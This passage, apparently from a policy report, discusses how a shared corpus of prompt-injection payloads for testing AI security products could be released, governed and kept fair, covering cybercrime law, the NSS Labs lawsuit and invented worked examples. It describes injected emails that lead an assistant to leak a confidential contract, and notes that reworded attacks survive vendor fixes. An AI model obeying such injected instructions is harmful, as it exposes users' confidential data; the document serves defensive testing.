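The case against release depends partly on who the attackers are. Unskilled attackers can't write their own prompt injections, but they can copy a published one into an email without any technical knowledge. Antivirus researchers had a milder version of this worry, because they were publishing ideas for attacks, while a tested payload is a finished attack. *Future Threats*, by Aycock and Maurushat, begins with the complaint that publishing research on future attacks gives virus writers ideas.

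Unfixed products are the most serious concern. A vendor can quickly block the exact text of a payload, but the same trick may still work when reworded until someone changes the model or limits what the agent can do. A published payload could therefore stay useful to attackers for months.

The labels in a corpus may help attackers more than the texts do. Someone choosing a text from LLMail-Inject at random would usually pick an attack that failed, but a list sorted by success rate would show them which attacks work most often. Builders can reduce this risk by leaving success rates out of the public version, since testers have to run their own baselines anyway.

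Results for individual products are even more sensitive, because if testers publish both the payloads and the outcome of every case, an attacker can look up which payloads a product misses. Testers should publish only one of the two until vendors have had time to respond.

Nobody seems to have good evidence on how often criminals copy attacks from benchmarks. The INFUSE results measure how often attacks work, not how often criminals copy them. Builders could collect some evidence by putting a distinctive harmless phrase in each public payload and asking vendors to look for it in real traffic. Builders would have to vary the phrase between payloads and keep the list from the vendors' developers, or products might learn to block the phrases. This method would still miss anyone who reworded the attack.

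Without that evidence, builders have to decide based on what they can measure. A payload that fails on current products and resembles public attacks should be safe enough to release openly. If a payload uses a new technique that works on a product people rely on, releasing it would probably help outside testers too little to justify the risk.

### Ways to release a payload

At a minimum, builders can publish a payload's record without the attack text. Outsiders would learn how the attack arrives and what harm it does, but they couldn't run it. If the record includes a fingerprint of the text, as EMBER's records do for programs, a vendor can check whether its training data contains an exact copy without seeing the payload. The description of a new technique should stay general, because a precise account of where the text is hidden may be all a skilled attacker needs.

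An inert version is better for checking connections and practising with the harness. Builders should clearly label it as inert so that nobody reports its results as a measure of protection.

Vetted testers can receive the full text of the payloads under an agreement not to pass it on. Antivirus researchers have long worked this way. EICAR describes researchers sending encrypted virus samples to colleagues they know and trust, and declining requests from strangers. Builders could trace leaks by changing a word in each tester's copy, but the testers would then be running slightly different attacks. A log of who received which version traces leaks less precisely but keeps the copies identical. Whoever maintains the set would also need fair rules for deciding whom to trust.

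For the most dangerous payloads, vendors could send their products to the maintainer, who would run the tests and return only the results. The payloads would stay on the maintainer's machines, except when a product sends them to a cloud service for analysis. But because only one organisation would run the tests, a fault in its equipment could affect every score without anyone noticing. To catch such faults, the maintainer could let visiting testers repeat a sample of the runs on site.

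Builders can also delay publishing a payload. They report the flaw privately to the company that can fix it, agree on a date and release the payload once the fix works. Security researchers often allow 90 days for ordinary software flaws. A fixed deadline works less well for prompt injection because the company may be unable to fix the underlying weakness in that time. If the attack still works at the deadline, builders can publish a general warning and keep the payload restricted.

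If the company also sells one of the security products under test, builders should normally finish testing before they reveal the payload, since the company could otherwise tune its product to that payload. But if the attack could seriously harm users, builders should report it immediately and drop it from that vendor's score.

### How the law treats attack tools

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) requires countries that join to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a device, including a computer program, designed or adapted primarily for offences such as illegal access or interference with data. This applies only when the person acts intentionally and without right, and intends someone to use the tool for such an offence.

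Paragraph 2 excludes tools made or shared for other purposes and gives "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system" as an example. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but they must still ban the sale and distribution of working passwords and access codes for criminal use. Invented credentials that don't work outside the test shouldn't fall under this ban.

It isn't obvious that the text of an email counts as a device or a computer program. British law is clearer on this point. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form. A file containing a payload would therefore almost certainly qualify. The section creates three offences, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison:

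- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article with the intention that someone will use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offence
- supplying or offering an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it that way
- obtaining an article in order to use it, or to have it supplied for use, in such an offence.

Section 3A, as Parliament passed it, has no express exemption for authorised testing. But the computer misuse offences it refers to all involve unauthorised access or other unauthorised acts, so a tester who runs a payload in an environment they control, with accounts and data they own, doesn't normally commit one.

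The second offence is more relevant to open release, because the builders don't know who will download the payload. The Act doesn't define "likely". In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service asks prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the article's sole purpose is to commit an offence and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. A warning like the one in INFUSE shows that the builders know misuse is possible, but doesn't necessarily mean they believe it is likely.

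Builders would be in a weaker position if they kept supplying a payload they knew criminals were using. They should record why they made each payload and who received it, and be able to withdraw it quickly. Other countries have different rules, so builders also need legal advice before they publish internationally.

### One payload from start to finish

This example uses MAIL-0042, the invented email payload from the sample record, but omits the attack text. The other details are also invented.

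The builders first try the payload on five deployed assistants, using their own accounts and an address they control. It fails in all 40 attempts on each of four assistants but works in 12 of 40 on the fifth. They therefore have to treat it as a payload that works on deployed products.

They then try the most similar public attack on the fifth assistant, where it works in 2 of 40 attempts, or 5%. The difference is 25 percentage points, plus or minus 16, so a release would probably give attackers something better than they already have.

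Outside testers would lose very little if the builders withheld the text, since one payload in a corpus of 200 equally weighted payloads can change a score by at most half a point. They would lose more if the builders withheld many payloads of the same type, because the public set would no longer cover that type properly.

The builders publish the record with the attack text removed, give the full version to vetted testers and immediately report the flaw to the assistant's maker. The maker's fix won't disable the payload in the reference environment, which uses a fixed open-weight model, so testing can continue. The builders ask the maker not to share the attack text with security vendors until the current round ends.

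After 90 days, the builders try the original text and 40 rewordings on the updated assistant. If the original fails every time but eight of the rewordings work, the maker has blocked the original wording but not the underlying attack, and the payload stays restricted. If none of the versions work, the builders check that security vendors whose products missed the attack have also had time to respond. They can then include the text in the next public version of the corpus.

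## Choosing who maintains the set and under what rules

A shared set needs a maintainer to keep it working after its first release, hold the restricted payloads and settle disputes about them. Vendors have a strong reason to try to influence the maintainer's decisions, because their sales may depend on them. Several organisations have done similar work, but none seems to have publicly committed to maintaining such a set for AI security products.

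### The maintainer's work

| Task | What it involves | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject payloads | Run baselines, look for near-duplicates, record the origin | Attacks that don't work count as successes for every product |
| Correct labels | Update categories and severity ratings | Testers select the wrong cases |
| Revalidate | Repeat the baselines after each model or agent update | Scores rise although no product has improved |
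| Issue versions | Publish fingerprints and a list of changes | Laboratories run different cases under one name |
| Grant access | Vet testers, log who received what | Restricted payloads leak, and nobody knows how |
| Hear disputes | Examine logs and repeat runs | Vendors take complaints to the press or the courts |
| Retire cases | Remove outdated or leaked payloads | Products keep earning credit for stopping old attacks |
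| Raise money | Pay staff, model bills and legal advice | The other work stops |

Even labels need regular updating. SecureIQLab maps its test scenarios to the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. It files oversized prompts under "Unbounded Consumption", a category in the 2025 list, but files floods of requests under "Model Denial of Service", a category from an older edition. A tester who selected cases by the 2025 category would miss the floods.

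Most of the cost would probably be people's time. In the earlier example, the maintainer of an 800-payload set checks about 400 candidates every six months. If two people each spend half an hour on every candidate, the checks take 400 hours, or $24,000 at $60 an hour. Revalidating all 800 payloads with ten runs each would cost $4,000 at 50 cents a run. Disputes, access requests and repairs to the environment would add more hours, so the maintainer would need at least one or two paid staff.

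Volunteers may not be enough to maintain a shared set. AMTSO says volunteers managed its ThreatList project, now halted, and also sat on the project's oversight board. However, a lack of volunteers may not be why the project ended.

### What the candidates have published

AMTSO has the most experience with tests of security products, and it adopted its agentic guidelines only about four months after the working group's first call. But its June draft didn't commit AMTSO to building or maintaining a shared set.

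Of the 14 contributors named in the draft, seven work for companies that run tests, six work for vendors and one is an individual member. Half come from two corporate groups: three from Artifact Security, which runs tests, and four from Gen Digital, including its subsidiary Avira. One of the three from Artifact Security is also AMTSO's president and chief executive, according to the organisation's June newsletter. A small group can easily end up relying on a few employers, though none of this shows that either company got what it wanted.

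MLCommons lets developers practise on half of the prompts in its AILuminate benchmark and keeps the other half hidden for official grading. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. A shared set of attacks could be divided the same way. But AILuminate tests whether a model gives harmful answers, so MLCommons would have to add agents, tools and mailboxes to test security products. Its members also include companies whose models it grades.

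Public institutes don't sell security products. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an improved version of AgentDojo in January 2025, under its former name. UK AISI publishes Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations, and took part in the joint testing exercise on agents. Both have experience attacking agents, but a new government could change either institute's priorities or cut its budget.

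The European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench, which compares guard models on 40 datasets, five of them new. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best scored 86%, and the best from any other company scored 82%. IBM calls GuardBench the first independent benchmark of its kind, but any vendor could still have trained on the 35 datasets that already existed. GuardBench covers text classification in five languages, not agents that use tools.

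OWASP is developing a system for scoring the risks of AI agents and has published version 0.8. The system could help a maintainer define severity, which AMTSO left for future versions of its guidelines. OWASP's projects are open to anyone, so outsiders can easily correct mistakes, but it would be hard to keep a held-out set secret in a public project.

A single laboratory could start soonest because it already has staff and equipment. SecureIQLab, for example, gives vendors two weeks to dispute results, keeps the final say on scoring and doesn't change results after publication. Its copyright terms forbid others to adapt its test plan or use it commercially without permission. Other laboratories would need a much more generous licence, and they might still hesitate to depend on a competitor.

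| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Money | Speed | Main legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMTSO | Tests of security products | Vendors and testers are members | Membership fees | Months for guidance | Competition law, because rivals set rules together |
| MLCommons | Hidden tests of models | AI developers are members | Mainly members | Would need to build agent tests first | Competition law |
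| Public institutes | Attacks on agents, datasets for guard models | No products to sell, but they answer to governments | Public budgets | Depends on political priorities | Freedom-of-information requests for restricted payloads |
| OWASP | Risk categories and scoring | Open to all, including vendors | Donations and sponsors | Depends on volunteers | Misuse of openly released attacks |
| Single laboratory | Product tests | Often sells services to vendors | Test income | Could start at once | Claims from vendors over bad results |

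No candidate is strong in every column, so it would make sense to divide the work.

### Separating the method from the attacks

Network firewall testing already divides similar work between an industry group and a standards body. NetSecOPEN, whose members are vendors, laboratories and test equipment makers, developed a common method for measuring firewalls and took it to the IETF working group for which Han and colleagues later wrote their draft on agents. The IETF published the method as RFC 9411 in March 2023, replacing a document from 2003.

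RFC 9411 explains how to measure a firewall's speed and delay while its security features are on. An appendix covers testing whether the firewall still detects attacks, but the document doesn't include a collection of attacks. NetSecOPEN separately certifies products based on tests by approved laboratories. The method can therefore stay the same for years while testers change the attacks.

A maintainer of AI security tests could likewise put its rules for baselines, resets and scoring in a document that rarely changes, and release new versions of the payloads often. But rules for measuring firewall speed are much easier to keep fixed, because a speed test doesn't become easier to pass when attackers change their techniques. New kinds of agent may need new reset and scoring rules. The IETF process also takes years, so AI security testers would need an interim method.

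### How AMTSO shares malware

AMTSO already handles dangerous material through its Real-Time Threat List. Vendors, laboratories, national incident-response teams and independent researchers contribute malware, and testers can download it. Members must upload at least 200 samples a day for full access, according to AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025). Non-member security firms can also contribute, but AMTSO may limit their downloads depending on other contributors' policies.

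A daily quota for contributed samples suits malware, which vendors collect automatically, but it would work badly for prompt injections. A vendor could meet the quota with reworded copies, while a university group that wrote 50 original attacks a year would never qualify. The maintainer could instead give access to testers who help with other work, such as repeating baselines or reviewing labels.

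According to AMTSO, ThreatList's participants elected the oversight board that decided which testers could have access without contributing samples. If most participants in a shared set were vendors, they could elect a board that decided who could test their products. The maintainer should therefore reserve a fixed share of the seats for testers and outside experts.

AMTSO's *RTTL License Agreement* (2020) and *ThreatList License Agreement and Terms* (2023) let users cite AMTSO as the source of the data but give them no other right to use its name. A similar rule would be useful for the shared set. A vendor could then say that a laboratory had tested its product with version 1.1, but not that the maintainer had approved the product.

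### The NSS Labs lawsuit

In September 2018, the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under American competition law. The suit was part of a longer feud between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*.

NSS Labs alleged that vendors met in February 2017 and agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard, and that they would then refuse to deal with any tester that didn't follow it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*).

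The standard AMTSO adopted in May 2018 requires testers to give vendors a test plan in advance. NSS Labs argued that vendors could use the plan to prepare their products for the exact threats in the test. It also alleged that vendors' licences banned comparative tests, and that a Symantec employee had told AMTSO's members that Symantec wouldn't deal with testers who ignored the standard.

The defendants argued that the standard had a plausible benefit, because tests are more likely to be fair if testers and vendors communicate. AMTSO said it had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members. ESET pointed out that it had voted against the standard. Symantec didn't contest the conspiracy allegations at that stage but argued that the claims failed for other reasons.

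American law protects organisations that develop standards from the strictest kind of competition claim, in which a court treats an agreement as illegal without weighing its effects. To qualify, an organisation must balance the interests of those involved. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (June 2019) noted AMTSO's admission that its vendor members outnumbered its testers. The department urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified, though it didn't say that NSS Labs was right.

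The court dismissed all the claims on 13 August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. It found no facts plausibly suggesting that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy. NSS Labs had also failed to define the relevant markets properly or show the defendants' power in them. The court didn't decide whether AMTSO qualified for the legal protection.

NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October but dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its response to the defendants' new motions was due, according to Wilson Sonsini, Symantec's law firm. The withdrawal left NSS Labs free to sue again. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced.

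CrowdStrike had already settled in May. TechTarget reported that, under the settlement, NSS Labs retracted its 2017 test results for CrowdStrike's product, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. No court decided whether the vendors had agreed to boycott NSS Labs.

A shared set could raise harder questions than the AMTSO standard did. Whoever maintains the set decides which attacks it includes, so vendors who controlled it would have more influence over scores.

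The maintainer can reduce this risk by keeping the set voluntary, since it mattered to the court that nobody had to follow AMTSO's standard. Vendors who take part should also promise not to boycott laboratories that use other attacks.

The Justice Department warned that a voting threshold such as 70% is no protection when one group holds most of the votes. For example, if an organisation has 30 vendors, eight testers and two universities, 70% of the votes is 28, so the vendors could pass any rule on their own. To prevent this, the organisation could require a majority of the vendors and a separate majority of the other ten members.

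### Conflicts of interest

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when vendors supply payloads that their own products already stop. In the earlier example, a vendor gained four points by supplying a fifth of the payloads. If the maintainer had capped that vendor's share at 5%, the vendor would have gained only one point.

A vendor can also supply attacks that a rival misses. Suppose two products each stop 152 of 190 attacks (80%). The first vendor then adds ten attacks that its own product stops and the second misses. The scores are now 81% and 76%, although the products did equally well on everyone else's attacks. Leaving the ten attacks out of only the first vendor's score would still give it 80% against 76%. Testers should therefore exclude one vendor's payloads at a time and recalculate every product's score.

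The maintainer should apply any cap on contributions to whole corporate groups. Otherwise, companies in the same group, such as Gen Digital and Avira, could each use a full allowance. Ownership can also change after a contribution. SecureIQLab lists Lakera as a Check Point product, so Check Point may now have access to the strong attacks that the b3 team withheld. The maintainer should ask contributors to report such changes and update the origin records.

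Testers have conflicts of interest as well. SecureIQLab funds its AI security test itself and promises not to charge vendors extra for being tested. But it sells them the right to use their results in marketing, and a vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy. A laboratory with this business model would earn more from an easy test, although there is no evidence that SecureIQLab has made its test easier for this reason. NSS Labs instead sold reports to vendors and users of the products it tested, and ran private tests for vendors. Laboratories that use the shared set should disclose how much money they receive from each vendor they test, and the set's maintainer shouldn't sell marketing rights.

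Sponsors may influence a set without changing any scores. A company that sells text classifiers might pay for more payloads of the kind classifiers handle well, but not for tool-call attacks. Sponsors should pay into a general fund, and none should provide so much that the maintainer couldn't operate without it. If one sponsor paid 40% of the budget, the staff would find it hard to reject that sponsor's complaints.

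A vendor's early access to the held-out set could invalidate the test. Vendors' employees can help write definitions and public payloads, but they shouldn't review the secret payloads. Staff who leave the maintainer for a vendor shouldn't work on that vendor's detection until the maintainer has retired the cases they saw.

Vendors could also use disputes to collect secret payloads. If a vendor disputed 40 of 200 held-out cases and saw the full text of each, it would learn a fifth of the set. A neutral expert could inspect the evidence on the vendor's behalf instead. The maintainer could also limit disputes per round but count only failed ones towards the limit, so that a vendor with many valid complaints could continue.

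Excluding vendors entirely would deprive the maintainer of much of the knowledge it needs, because vendors see attacks on real customers that a university or public institute might never encounter. AMTSO says in a press release that nearly a third of the samples submitted to its sharing platform appeared there first. This is AMTSO's own figure and concerns malware, but it suggests that pooled contributions contain material that is hard to find elsewhere. Without vendors, the set would depend more on competitions and published research, whose attacks may differ from those that criminals use.

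It's therefore better to let vendors contribute under rules that limit their influence.

| Rule | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| No corporate group supplies more than 5% of payloads | Limits how far a vendor can raise its own score | Ten vendors could still supply half the set |
| The maintainer publishes how many payloads came from each source | Readers can see who shaped the set | A vendor could pass attacks through a friendly researcher |
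| Reviewers step aside from cases that affect their employer or its direct rivals | Prevents the most obvious bias | Few experts may remain |
| An outside auditor checks a sample of decisions each year | Can reveal favouritism | The auditor needs access to secret payloads |

The auditor could check for bias with a simple test. Suppose the maintainer rejected 30 of 100 payloads from small vendors but only 10 of 100 from large ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, plus or minus 11, so it probably isn't chance, but the small vendors' payloads may have been worse. The auditor could remove the vendors' names from a sample of payloads from both groups and have new reviewers judge them. If the gap disappeared, the original reviewers had probably favoured the large vendors.

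The most practical arrangement may be for AMTSO to manage the method, submissions and public payloads, since it already brings vendors and testers together. A public institute could hold the secret payloads and choose the auditor, while laboratories would run the tests and publish their own results. AMTSO's vendor members could then contribute their expertise without access to the secret payloads. The organisations would need a written agreement, and the institute would need a long-term budget. If no institute agreed, MLCommons would be a reasonable alternative because it already keeps prompts secret, though some of its members also sell security products.

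### One disputed payload

In this invented example, version 1.0 of the set contains 200 attacks. In one of them, MAIL-0107, the user asks the assistant to send a meeting agenda to a dishonest consultant. An email from the consultant contains an instruction to attach a confidential contract as well. The harness records a leak if the contract's canary value reaches the consultant's mailbox, which the tester controls.

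Product A removes the consultant's instruction and lets the assistant send the agenda. The laboratory records a miss, and the vendor complains.

1. *Complaint.* The vendor sends the laboratory its product logs and the number of each disputed run within two weeks. The laboratory forwards the complaint to the maintainer, because the leak check belongs to the shared set.
2. *Notice.* The maintainer tells every laboratory that results for MAIL-0107 are in doubt, without naming the vendor.
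3. *Review.* Three reviewers with no connection to the vendor or its rivals run the user's request ten times without the attack or any security product. The harness reports a leak every time. Someone had copied the contract's canary value into the agenda by mistake.
4. *Search.* The reviewers find the same agenda in 11 other attacks, so the fault affects 12 cases.
5. *Correction.* The maintainer removes the value from the agenda and repeats the baseline runs. It then issues version 1.1, which retires the 12 old identifiers and adds 12 new ones.

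Product B had blocked the whole message, including the agenda, in all 12 cases, so the harness recorded 12 successes for B and 12 misses for A.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 as published | 158 of 200 (79.0%) | 171 of 200 (85.5%) |
| Version 1.0 without the 12 cases | 158 of 188 (84.0%) | 159 of 188 (84.6%) |

The gap shrinks from 6.5 points to about half a point. Leaving out the 12 cases is safer than having the laboratories search their saved messages for the contract and score the cases again, because the misplaced value may have affected how some products treated the agenda.

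The correction affects earlier scores in different ways.

| Comparison | Still valid? |
|---|---|
| Two version 1.0 scores as published | No, because the fault affected products differently |
| Two version 1.0 scores recalculated on the 188 cases | Yes |
| A recalculated 1.0 score and a 1.1 score on the same 188 cases | Yes, if the model, environment and settings are the same |
| Full scores on versions 1.0 and 1.1 | No |

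A laboratory that published only a total can't give readers an exact corrected score. If it reported that a product stopped 160 of 200 cases, the product may have stopped anywhere from none to all of the 12 faulty ones, so its score on the other 188 could be anything from 78.7% to 85.1%. This is another reason to publish the outcome of each case once it is safe.

SecureIQLab's rule against changing published results would be too strict for a shared set, because one fault in the set can affect reports from many laboratories. The laboratories should keep the original reports available and attach a dated correction with the recalculated scores.

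Vendor A complained because the fault lowered its score, but vendor B had no reason to report a fault that raised its own. If the maintainer corrects only the errors that vendors complain about, scores will tend to rise with each round of disputes. The auditor should therefore also check a random sample of undisputed cases, including attacks that products appeared to stop.
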